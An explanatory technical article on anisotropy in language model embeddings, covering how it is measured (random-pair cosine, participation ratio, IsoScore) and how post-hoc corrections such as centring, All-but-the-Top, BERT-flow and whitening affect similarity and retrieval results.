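# Anisotropy in language model representations and its effect on similarity search

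## What anisotropy is and how it is measured

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over the directions of their space. Language models turn text into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and search systems rank documents by the angle between each document's vector and the query's, with the smallest angle first. If the vectors were isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions, the vectors of two unrelated texts would nearly always be close to a right angle apart. In most models that researchers have measured, the vectors instead share a large common component or vary mostly along a few directions, so unrelated texts score as similar. Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy and whether it is a problem. Some regard it as a defect to correct, some blame the use of angles to measure similarity, and others think the structure is harmless or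 useful.

### From text to ranking

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in its token embedding matrix, a table learned in training that holds one fixed vector of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors don't yet depend on context, so the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

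A transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds context to token vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens (the attention step), then transforms each vector separately (the feed-forward step). The vector that a layer produces for a token is called a hidden representation. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, treat the hidden representations of a text as one block of numbers with three axes: layers, tokens and dimensions. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 640 hidden representations. A model that generates text also has a token embedding matrix at its output, which is sometimes the same matrix it uses at the input. The model scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying that token's row in the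 output matrix with the final hidden representation.

A search system needs one vector for a whole text, called the text embedding. Producing it from the model's token vectors is called pooling. The usual method averages the token vectors of the last layer. Another takes the vector of a single token, such as the marker that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, places at the start of every input. A base model has learned only to predict text, but most models intended for search have also had contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

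In the literature, "embedding" can mean a row of the token embedding matrix, a hidden representation, or a text embedding. These form separate collections of vectors, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

To answer a query, the system compares the query's embedding x with each document's embedding y by their cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x·y is the inner product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1 it equals the inner product, which is how Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write the retrieval score. Unit length is the common case. When Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, audited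 29 embedding models, 28 of them produced vectors of length 1.

Two scores for ranking quality are common in this field. MRR@10 takes the position of the first relevant document in the top ten and averages its reciprocal over all queries. nDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the top ten documents, weighting the document at rank i by 1/log₂(1 + i), and divides the sum by the highest total that any ordering could reach. If a query has one relevant document and the system ranks it third, the query's reciprocal rank is 1/3 and its nDCG@10 is 1/log₂4, or 0.5. Both scores depend only on the order of the documents, so high cosines need not lower them.

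### A mean offset and dominant directions

The mean μ of N vectors in d dimensions is their average, the centre of the cloud they form. Their covariance is a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and, in the other entries, measures of how pairs of coordinates vary together around μ. The first principal direction, u₁, is the direction along which the vectors have the largest variance, λ₁. Each later direction has the largest variance possible at right angles to all the earlier ones, so u₂ has variance λ₂, u₃ has variance λ₃, and so on. The λs add up to the total variance.

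A cloud can be lopsided in two ways. It has a mean offset if μ is far from the origin, so that every vector contains a large shared component. It has dominant directions if one or a few of the λs account for a disproportionate share of the total variance. Sometimes a single coordinate, called a rogue dimension, has values so large that it determines most cosine scores. It contributes to the mean offset if its values are large and steady, and to a dominant direction if they vary widely.

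Vectors can have either form of anisotropy without the other. If the points form a round ball far from the origin, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, but their variance around the mean is equal in every direction. Points in a long, thin cluster centred on the origin have a mean of zero, but nearly all their variance lies along one line.

In real models too, an extreme mean offset can occur with dominant directions or almost without them. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, counted how many principal directions it takes to cover 98% of the variance of hidden representations. For Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, the count at the layer they examined was 2. For Meta's older OPT-6.7B it was 3,477, out of 4,096 dimensions. Yet the average cosine between random pairs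 was 0.99 in both models. Dominant directions can also remain after the offset is removed. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied static word vectors, an older technology that, like a token embedding matrix, gives each word one fixed vector. The mean vectors they found were between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After they subtracted the mean (centring), about 10 of the 300 directions still had far more variance than the rest.

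The phrase "first principal component" often causes confusion between the two forms, because some authors compute it on centred vectors and others skip the centring. Without centring, the analysed matrix is the covariance plus μμᵀ, and a long μ dominates it. Ren and colleagues checked this on five embedding models. In the four with a long μ, the uncentred top direction was almost identical to the mean direction (cosines of 0.9998 or higher). The centred top direction was much less aligned with the mean, with cosines of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.51. A dominant direction reported without centring may therefore be a mean offset.

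### What the average cosine of random pairs measures

The most popular measure of anisotropy is the random-pair cosine: draw many pairs of unrelated items and average their cosines. For vectors of unit length it has a simple relation to μ. Let x and y be independent draws from the collection. The inner product is a sum of products of coordinates, and for independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages. Hence

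E[cos(x, y)] = E[x·y] = E[x]·E[y] = μ·μ = ‖μ‖².

The expected cosine between two random embeddings is the squared length of the mean vector μ. Ren and colleagues measured ‖μ‖ for 38 embedding models on 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct the length was 0.85, so two random sentences should have an average cosine of 0.85², or about 0.72. For the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 it was 0.19, which gives about 0.04. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be ordinary for unrelated sentences in multilingual-e5-large-instruct but a strong match in all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

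Hidden representations do not have unit length, so the identity is exact only after each vector has been scaled to length 1, but a rough version works well without scaling. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both the random-pair cosine and a mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For StarEncoder, a model of program code, the ratio ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 across layers. The squares of these values, 0.94 and 0.98, match the measured cosines.

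Cosines between random isotropic vectors have mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the axes are rotated so that a fixed vector x lies along the first one, its cosine with a random unit vector y is y's first coordinate. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0. The squares of y's d coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 between such vectors is unremarkable in 16 dimensions but almost never occurs in the spaces that language models use. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot simulated this distribution in a range of dimensions and found that the average cosines of real transformers lay far outside it.

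Dominant directions widen the spread of cosines between random pairs but don't change the average, so an average of zero does not rule them out. For independent unit vectors with zero mean, the variance of the cosine is the sum of the squared λs. If all λs equal 1/d, this is 1/d, as before. If the vectors' variance is split evenly among 20 directions, the variance of the cosine is 1/20, however large d is. The standard deviation is then about 0.22, so unrelated pairs quite often score above 0.3 or below −0.3.

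### Measures of the spread of variance

Detecting dominant directions requires looking at the λs themselves. The simplest measure is the top direction's share of the variance, λ₁ divided by the sum of all the λs. Holmström and colleagues similarly counted the directions needed to account for 98% of the variance, but this count depends on the chosen threshold.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

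PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio (PR) equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance, so it works as an effective number of directions. With two directions, variances of 3 and 1 give a PR of 16/10, or 1.6, and variances of 75 and 1 give 1.03. For zero-mean unit vectors, 1/PR is the cosine variance derived above.

The participation ratio measures how many directions share the scatter, not how large the scatter is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in embeddings of metaphors that 15 language models wrote on twelve topics. Within each model, the metaphors about time had the least scatter of any topic. Yet time ranked 11th or 12th, from fewest directions to most, on participation ratio and a related measure, because its small scatter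 was spread over many directions.

Mu and Viswanath proposed a measure that responds to both forms of anisotropy. For a matrix W whose rows are the vectors w, and a unit vector c, they take the partition function Z(c), the sum of exp(c·w) over all rows. If the rows spread evenly, Z(c) should hardly depend on c. The measure is the ratio of extremes,

I(W) = min Z(c) / max Z(c),

which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for isotropy. A series expansion shows what drives it. To first order, I(W) is approximately (1 − ‖μ‖)/(1 + ‖μ‖), so it reaches 1 only if the mean is zero. The next order brings in the largest and smallest singular values of W, which must be equal. Nobody can search every unit vector c, so in practice researchers try only the eigenvectors of WᵀW. With that shortcut Mu and Viswanath obtained 0.7 for the word2vec word vectors and 0.065 for GloVe, another widely used set. *On Isotropy Calibration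 of Transformers* (2021) pairs this ratio with a second one, the standard deviation of Z(c) over the same eigenvectors divided by its average, which is 0 for isotropy.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, wanted a measure of the covariance alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the variances along the principal directions into one vector (λ₁, …, λ_d) and rescale it to length √d.
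2. Measure its distance from (1, 1, …, 1), the vector that perfectly even variances would give.
3. Divide by the largest distance possible, √(2(d − √d)), to get an isotropy defect δ between 0 and 1.
4. Convert the defect into a fraction of dimensions in use, φ = (d − δ²(d − √d))²/d², and stretch that to the range from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (dφ − 1)/(d − 1).

The formula looks more exotic than it is. The squared distance in step 2 equals 2d − 2√(d·PR). Put that through the remaining steps and φ becomes PR/d, so that

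IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(d − 1).

IsoScore is thus the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh derive the same result geometrically in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024). They express the defect through the angle between the vector of variances and the all-ones vector, and the squared cosine of that angle is PR/d.

| Measure | Value if isotropic | Responds to a mean offset | Responds to dominant directions |
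|---|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine | 0 | yes | no |
| Length of μ (unit vectors) | 0 | yes | no |
| Variance share of top direction | 1/d | no | yes |
| Participation ratio | d | no | yes |
| I(W) | 1 | yes | yes |
| IsoScore | 1 | no | yes |

The measures based on λs all need a large sample. N points can vary in at most N − 1 directions, so the participation ratio of 700 vectors cannot exceed 699, even if the space has 768 dimensions and the source varies equally in all of them. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) shows with simulated data that IsoScore comes out well below its true value unless the points greatly outnumber the dimensions. The paper proposes a variant, IsoScore*, that stabilises the estimate by blending in a covariance from a larger sample.

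### The case against random-pair cosine

Rudman and colleagues start from the statistical definition, under which a distribution is isotropic if its covariance is proportional to the identity matrix, whatever its mean. This means that the variance is equal in every direction and the dimensions are uncorrelated. They derived six requirements from this definition and tested each measure against them in simulations. A measure should be unaffected by the mean, the overall scale, and rotation; fall as one variance outgrows the rest; rise in proportion to the number of dimensions in use; and reflect the whole cloud of points even when a small part of it is extreme. By their count, random-pair cosine met only the rotation requirement, and IsoScore met all six.

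Two of their demonstrations provide most of the evidence. In the first, they moved a ten-dimensional cloud of points with equal variance in every direction away from the origin. The average cosine between random pairs rose towards 1, which is usually read as extreme anisotropy, although the covariance had not changed. Conversely, centring brings the average cosine to about 0 for a cloud of any shape, even a needle. A low average cosine after centring is therefore not evidence of restored isotropy, because it does not measure how evenly the variance is distributed.

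I(W) did somewhat better but also tracks the mean. Its value ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 across rotated copies of the same cloud. The eigenvector shortcut is probably the cause, since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary and Z(c) generally differs from Z(−c).

The mathematics here is right, but how serious an objection it is to random-pair cosine depends on the purpose. Random-pair cosine fails as a measure of how evenly variance is spread, but by the identity above it measures the mean offset exactly. That offset shifts the average score of unrelated texts in a search system that compares raw vectors by cosine. Reporting a measure of each property is sensible. Holmström and colleagues do this, as do Meyer and Buys (2026) in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*.

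### Measurements from 2019 to 2026

The debate about contextual models began with an observation in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh studied three models of the time: ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks, and the 12-layer versions of the transformers BERT and GPT-2. He ran sentences from public tests of textual similarity through each model, sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random for each layer, and averaged the cosines between their vectors.

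In GPT-2, the random-pair cosine was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. In BERT and ELMo, it also tended to be higher in higher layers, though BERT's second-to-last layer was well above its last. It was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its spelling without any context. Ethayarajh concluded that the representations "occupy a narrow cone" and that high anisotropy accompanies putting words in context.

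Ethayarajh's immediate purpose was to correct similarity scores for anisotropy. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word sounds high, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are unusually far apart. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average cosine between random words from every similarity measured in that layer. For a different statistic, Ethayarajh used a second baseline, the share of variance explained by the first principal component among random words. The formula for this share does not subtract the mean vector first, so when that vector is long, this baseline also mainly reflects the mean. The 2019 results are therefore strong evidence of a mean offset but weak evidence about dominant directions.

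In 2021, Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, on a corpus of Wikipedia text. Every model scored below 0.18 at every layer, and GPT and GPT-2 scored near the minimum, which is the value when all variance lies along a single line. IsoScore did not fall noticeably from lower to higher layers, so the layer trend that Ethayarajh found comes from the offset. They also obtained lower random-pair cosines than earlier studies and attributed the difference to those studies' small samples. Small samples seem unlikely to explain a large difference, because an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or in how each study drew its words are at least as likely to be the cause.

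Newer and larger base models show offsets as large as GPT-2's. Holmström and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs of hidden representations per layer from sentences in ten languages. Across 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, random-pair cosines ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they examined. Diera and colleagues averaged token vectors over whole programs and found cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 across the layers of StarEncoder, 0.74 to 0.97 for CodeLlama and 0.84 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

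The value also varies by language within a model. Meyer and Buys fed sentences in 30 languages to nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, languages with less text on the web tend to have a higher random-pair cosine and a lower IsoScore (rank correlations with the amount of web text are −0.95 and 0.85, respectively). They computed IsoScore from 5,000 tokens, a fairly small sample for a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the sample size was the same for every language, so the comparison between languages should still be valid.

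Pooling also affects the average cosine. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) took sentence vectors from RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, without further training. The average cosine was 0.984 when they averaged the token vectors and 0.9985 when they used the start marker. The pairs came from a similarity benchmark in which many of the sentences are related, so both figures overstate the cosine of random pairs. The difference is still informative, because the average cosine was about ten times as far from 1 with averaged vectors as with the start marker.

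Models built for search vary far more than base models. Ren and colleagues found values of ‖μ‖ from 0.19 to 0.86, which correspond to random-pair cosines from 0.04 to 0.74. In 20 of the 38 models, μ had a length of at least 0.75, but that proportion is not a reliable guide to embedding models in general, because the researchers deliberately added models with a long μ after their first results. For the multilingual E5 model, μ barely depended on language. An average over ten languages had a length of 0.843, against 0.849 for English alone, and pointed in almost the same direction. An instruction placed before the text mattered more. A classification instruction lengthened μ to 0.926 and turned it by about 30 degrees, while a search instruction turned it by only 8 degrees. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small,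 which is at the low end of the range for random pairs.

A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the model's baseline b, the average cosine between random pairs at a given layer. Park and colleagues replace each similarity s with (s − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated texts average 0 and identical ones score 1. A raw cosine of 0.97 becomes 0.4 when b is 0.95, but stays at about 0.97 when b is 0.1.

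## The view that embeddings should be corrected after training

Supporters of correction hold that a language model's vectors already contain the meaning of a text, but that a component common to all the vectors obscures it in cosine similarity comparisons. They argue that transforming the finished vectors can recover the meaning without retraining the model. The transformation takes little compute and needs no human labels. The main methods range from subtracting a single vector to equalising the variance in every direction.

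### Why the meaning might be present but hidden

The argument for correcting embeddings after training grew out of BERT's unexpectedly poor performance on sentence similarity tests. Researchers often test text embeddings by comparing the cosines of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, usually multiplied by 100. On STS-B, a standard set of such pairs, averaged BERT vectors scored 47, while averaged static GloVe word vectors scored 58. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether BERT's vectors lacked information about meaning or whether the cosine failed to capture it.

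They had a theoretical reason to expect the meaning to be there. BERT learns to fill in masked words. It gives word x in context c a probability proportional to exp(h_c·w_x), where h_c is the hidden representation of the context and w_x is the word's row in the token embedding matrix. In a well-trained model, the product is roughly

h_c·w_x ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ_c.

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often x and c occur together than they would by chance. The term log p(x) depends only on the word's frequency, and λ_c only on the context. Training moves h_c towards the vectors of words that fit the context, so the vectors of two contexts that suit the same words should end up close together.

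Li and colleagues suspected that the frequency term interferes with this. In BERT's token embedding matrix, the vectors of the 100 most frequent words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for words ranked beyond 5,000, and the rarer words were also further from their nearest neighbours. These measurements are on single words, so applying them to sentence vectors is conjecture. Research on static word vectors gives the conjecture some support, since Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the top two principal directions is closely related to its frequency.

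BERT's cosines also depended heavily on wording. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into another, had a correlation of −25 with human ratings on STS-B and −50 with BERT's cosines. A pair like "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" therefore tends to get too high a cosine.

The best evidence that embeddings contain semantic information that cosine similarity misses is that corrections work without labels. A correction applies the same fixed transformation to every sentence's vector, so it cannot add information about any particular sentence. If the cosines agree much better with human ratings afterwards, the relevant information must already have been in the vectors. On the STS-B validation set, Li and colleagues' correction raised this agreement from 59 to 74. It also brought the cosines' correlation with edit distance to −28, close to the correlation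 between human ratings and edit distance.

Some recent work still states the view strongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that retrieval rankings become nearly random if all cosines exceed 0.7, and recommends whitening as a simple and effective fix. This does not follow, because scores that all exceed 0.7 can still be in the right order. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that correction brings cosines closer to human judgement for models like BERT.

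### Centring and projecting off the mean direction

Centring, the mildest correction, subtracts the mean μ from every query and document vector e and rescales the result to length 1:

e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖.

Before the rescaling, the inner product of a query x and a document y becomes

(x − μ)·(y − μ) = x·y − x·μ − y·μ + ‖μ‖².

For a given query, x·μ and ‖μ‖² are the same for every document, so apart from the rescaling, centring can change the order only through y·μ, which lowers the ranking of documents close to the common direction. Centring remains routine in research on current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which examines six large recent models, applies it before computing any cosine.

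A slightly stronger correction removes everything that a vector has along the mean direction μ̂ = μ/‖μ‖:

e′ = e − (e·μ̂)μ̂, again rescaled to length 1.

If the mean embedding μ is (0.8, 0) and an embedding e is (0.96, 0.28), then before rescaling, centring leaves (0.16, 0.28) and projection leaves (0, 0.28). If the estimate of μ is too short, say (0.7, 0), centring leaves (0.26, 0.28), but projection still leaves (0, 0.28). Ren and colleagues derive this result in general, showing that to first order, projection cancels any estimation error parallel to μ, whereas centring keeps it.

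In their tests on 38 embedding models, projection did better than centring on classification in 23 models and on retrieval in 35. Sampling error in the estimated mean is unlikely to explain this. The error in the mean of N independent unit vectors has an expected squared length of (1 − ‖μ‖²)/N, so with their 100,000 Wikipedia sentences its length is typically about 0.003 or less. Differences between Wikipedia and the test texts seem a more likely source of error. Projection may also help by removing uninformative variation along μ̂. Compared with leaving the vectors uncorrected, projection clearly improved classification in 29 models and clearly worsened it in none. The gains were small, ranging from 0.13 to 0.76 percentage points in four models with a long μ.

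### All-but-the-Top

Dominant directions remain after centring. All-but-the-Top, which Mu and Viswanath designed for static word vectors, removes both forms of anisotropy in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every vector: ṽ = v − μ.
2. Compute the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the centred vectors.
3. Delete each vector's component along the first D of them: v′ = ṽ − (u₁·ṽ)u₁ − … − (u_D·ṽ)u_D.

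The only setting is D, the number of directions to remove. Mu and Viswanath suggest about d/100, which is 3 for vectors with 300 dimensions. They remove the strongest directions, whereas people usually remove noise by dropping the weakest. They justify this by the link between the strongest directions and word frequency. If those directions mostly reflect how common a word is, they add little information about its meaning but greatly affect its cosine similarities.

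It also matters which data the directions are computed from. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017) had already removed one direction from sentence vectors, but they computed it separately for each dataset. Mu and Viswanath, who compute theirs from the whole vocabulary, note that a direction computed from one dataset may capture whatever its sentences have in common, such as all being news headlines.

All-but-the-Top improved word2vec on all seven sets of word pairs with human similarity ratings, and GloVe on six. On the other, GloVe's score fell from 77.0 to 74.4. When Mu and Viswanath averaged word vectors into sentence vectors, the correction raised agreement with human ratings from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec. This fits the theory, because word2vec was already much closer to isotropic by the measure I(W). The correction raised I(W) to 0.6 for GloVe and 0.95 for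 word2vec.

Correction should help less with word analogies. To complete "Texas is to Houston as … is to Chicago", a program subtracts one word vector from another, which already cancels most of what the two vectors have in common. The gains were about half a point or smaller. The results for text classification are harder to judge. Corrected vectors did better in 34 of 40 combinations of dataset, word vectors and neural network, but Mu and Viswanath reported the best result from several values of D, which favours the corrected vectors.

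Some supporters of correction criticize direction removal. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring social bias in word vectors, objects that removing directions discards information and that the right number to remove, D, differs from model to model.

### BERT-flow

BERT-flow, the method that Li and colleagues proposed, aims to even out the vectors without deleting anything. It learns an invertible function f that turns samples from a standard Gaussian, a round cloud centred on the origin, into BERT's sentence vectors. After training, the system applies the inverse f⁻¹ to each sentence vector u and compares the results by cosine. Training maximises the average of

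log p(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(u)/∂u|

over a collection of sentences, where p is the density of the Gaussian. The first term rewards a function that places vectors near the origin, where the density is highest. On its own, it would shrink the whole collection to a point. The second term prevents this, because the determinant measures how much f⁻¹ expands or contracts the space around u.

Most neural networks have no simple inverse, so BERT-flow uses additive coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, passes the first through unchanged, and adds a function of the first to the second:

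y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + g(x₁).

Subtracting g(y₁) from y₂ undoes the layer, whatever network g is. Randomly permuting the coordinates between layers ensures that every coordinate eventually changes, and further steps rescale them. BERT's weights stay fixed.

Li and colleagues compared flow with simpler corrections on STS-B, using vectors from BERT's last layer. The raw vectors scored 47.3. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) raised the score to 55.5. Standardising and then removing the top six directions gave 63.5, and flow gave 65.6. They attribute flow's lead to the useful information that direction removal discards. They may be right, but simple linear corrections achieve 16 points of flow's 18-point gain.

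*TSDAE* (2021) reproduced the published scores with a separate implementation. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) collects later criticisms, including slow training and a result below plain BERT averages when Euclidean distance replaces cosine similarity.

### Whitening

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, replaced the neural network with a formula. Let Σ be the covariance of the embeddings and write it as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ holds their variances. The whitened vector is

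x̃ = (x − μ)UΛ^(−1/2).

Whitening centres the vector, finds its coordinate along each principal direction, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, √λᵢ. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) published the same idea a week later in *WhiteningBERT* and needed fewer than ten lines of code.

Su and colleagues justify whitening on the grounds that the usual cosine formula gives the true angle between two vectors only if the coordinate axes are at right angles and have equal units. They take anisotropy as a sign that BERT's coordinates refer to axes that don't meet these conditions, which whitening corrects. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. Embeddings can vary more in some directions than in others even when the axes meet both conditions. Whitening assumes that a difference of one standard deviation matters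 equally in every direction.

To see what follows from that assumption, suppose a collection of two-dimensional embeddings has mean zero, with variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The query is (10, 1), document A is (12, −1) and document B is (1, 1). The raw cosines with the query are 0.98 for A and 0.77 for B, so A ranks first. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, giving (1, 1) for the query, (1.2, −1) for A and (0.1, 1) for B. A's cosine drops to 0.09 while B's stays at 0.77, so B now ranks first.

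Which order is better depends on what the axes represent. If the first axis mostly reflects text length and the second reflects topic, whitening has correctly ranked the document on the right topic first. But if the second axis is noise, A was the right answer, and whitening has made the noise count 100 times as much relative to the first axis, so chance can decide the ranking. If the query's second coordinate changes from 1 to −1, the raw order stays the same, with cosines of 1.00 for A and 0.63 for B, but the whitened order reverses, with cosines of 0.996 for A and −0.63 for B. Whitening uses only the variances, which are the same whether the weak axis represents topic or noise.

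One remedy is to drop the weakest directions. Su and colleagues keep only the first k columns of UΛ^(−1/2), reasoning that a coordinate that hardly varies contributes little. This also shrinks the search index. At four bytes per number, a million vectors take up about 3.1 gigabytes with 768 dimensions and about 1.0 gigabyte with 256. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies whitening with fewer dimensions outside search, using it to choose training examples for language models.

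Another remedy is to whiten less. Dividing each coordinate by λᵢ^(γ/2) leaves the centred vectors' proportions alone if γ is 0 and whitens them fully if γ is 1. In the example, γ = 0.5 gives cosines of 0.85 for A and 0.57 for B, so A stays in front. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2026), in *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval*, set γ automatically:

1. Average the smallest 10% of the variances and treat the result as the noise floor σ².
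2. Compute a signal-to-noise ratio for each direction, SNR(i) = (λᵢ − σ²)/σ², replacing negative values with 0.
3. Find the bend where the curve of these ratios stops falling steeply, and call the ratio there S.
4. If the index keeps k directions, set γ = SNR(k)/S, or 1 if that is smaller.

The weakest direction in the index thus determines how strongly the method rescales all of them. For one retrieval model, the same researchers found that the best γ was 0.95 with 64 directions and 0.15 with 768, which supports the idea that the weak directions are mostly noise. *ACE* (2026) offers similar control through a linear autoencoder with an adjustable penalty. In product recommendation, it improved Recall@20, the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20, by up to 12.4%.

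### The original results for flow and whitening

The early evidence for flow and whitening comes mainly from seven collections of sentence pairs: STS-B, the STS tasks of 2012 to 2016, and SICK-R. The table gives averages over all seven for 12-layer BERT, calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues published. The vectors are averages over BERT's first and last layers. Li and colleagues wrote that they used the last two layers, but Su and colleagues found that Li's code used the first and last. The NLI sentences come from two large datasets on whether one sentence implies another.

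| Correction | Fitted on NLI sentences | Fitted on the test collections' own sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| BERT-flow | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Whitening, 768 dimensions | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Whitening, 256 dimensions | 67.7 | 69.9 |

Whitening roughly matched flow when both were fitted on the test sentences (without the ratings), and did better when neither was. Dropping two-thirds of the dimensions did not lower scores on average. But the best number of dimensions varied a lot. With whitening fitted on NLI sentences, it ranged from 109 for SICK-R to 759 for STS-16, and Su and colleagues chose these numbers using the test scores.

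Huang, Tang and colleagues tested four models on the same collections. Whitening raised the average score from 63.0 to 67.8 for BERT, from 59.5 to 67.7 for RoBERTa and from 64.1 to 68.3 for DistilBERT. On SICK-R, however, it lowered the scores of all four models. For BERT, pooling mattered more than whitening. Averaging the last layer's token vectors instead of using the start marker raised the score from 33.5 to 56.0, and including the first layer raised it to 63.0.

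The fourth model, LaBSE, improved only from 71.6 to 71.7. Its training had already pulled sentences and their translations together, and Huang, Tang and colleagues think this left whitening little to improve. Su and colleagues also found a smaller benefit for SBERT, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Whitening fitted on NLI sentences raised its average score by 1.8 points, compared with 3.9 for plain BERT. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA but not for SimCSE, which was trained contrastively, or for OpenAI's embeddings. These results therefore support whitening most strongly for models without contrastive training, which few search systems now use.

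Some of the gain on sentence similarity tests may also be impossible to carry over to search. A similarity test ranks pairs with different first sentences together, so the term x·μ in the centring formula varies from pair to pair, and removing it can raise the score. In search, x·μ is constant for each query, so removing it cannot change the order of the documents. *Just Rank* (2022) found a similar gap on other downstream tasks, where All-but-the-Top, flow and whitening had no clear benefit or did harm, despite greatly improving similarity scores.

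Li and colleagues ran the early test that comes closest to search on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may or may not contain the answer. They scored the cosines by AUC, the chance that a correct pair scores higher than an incorrect one. For a BERT model that had learned to compare sentences, flow raised the AUC from 70.3% to 76.2%, and to 72.5% when they fitted the flow on NLI sentences. This is a meaningful gain on question–answer matching, but the task is to judge given pairs, not to find one passage among millions. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) later applied flow and whitening to retrieval itself.

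### Practical objections and the replies to them

A correction needs a sample of text to estimate the mean and, for the stronger methods, the covariance. The choice of sample can matter a great deal. In the table above, BERT-flow gained 5.9 points when fitted to the test sentences but only 1.7 when fitted to NLI sentences. Supporters can reply that fitting requires no labels and that the owner of a search system already has its documents. A general sample may be enough for the mildest methods. Ren and colleagues estimated μ once per model from Wikipedia and used it for hundreds of tasks.

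Whitening needs a much larger sample than centring, because the covariance of 4,096-dimensional vectors has 8.4 million distinct entries. The samples used by Forooghi and colleagues may have been too small. In their tests, whitening lowered classification accuracy in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, and the losses were largest for models with 4,096 dimensions. On one dataset of 3,777 reviews, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90% to 61%. If they fitted the covariance on each dataset separately, as their description suggests, at least 320 of the 4,096 variances in that dataset were zero, and whitening divided by numbers that were only rounding error. Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and its average accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 76.3%.

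Collections also change over time. A shop that starts selling furniture as well as books will have a different mean and covariance a year later. Su and colleagues answer that both are easy to keep up to date. When vector number n + 1 arrives, the new mean is

μₙ₊₁ = (n/(n + 1)) μₙ + (1/(n + 1)) xₙ₊₁,

and a similar rule updates the covariance, so the system never has to go back through old documents to compute them. The reply is only half an answer, however. Documents whitened with last year's matrix are not comparable with queries whitened with this year's, so every update of the transformation means converting the stored vectors again.

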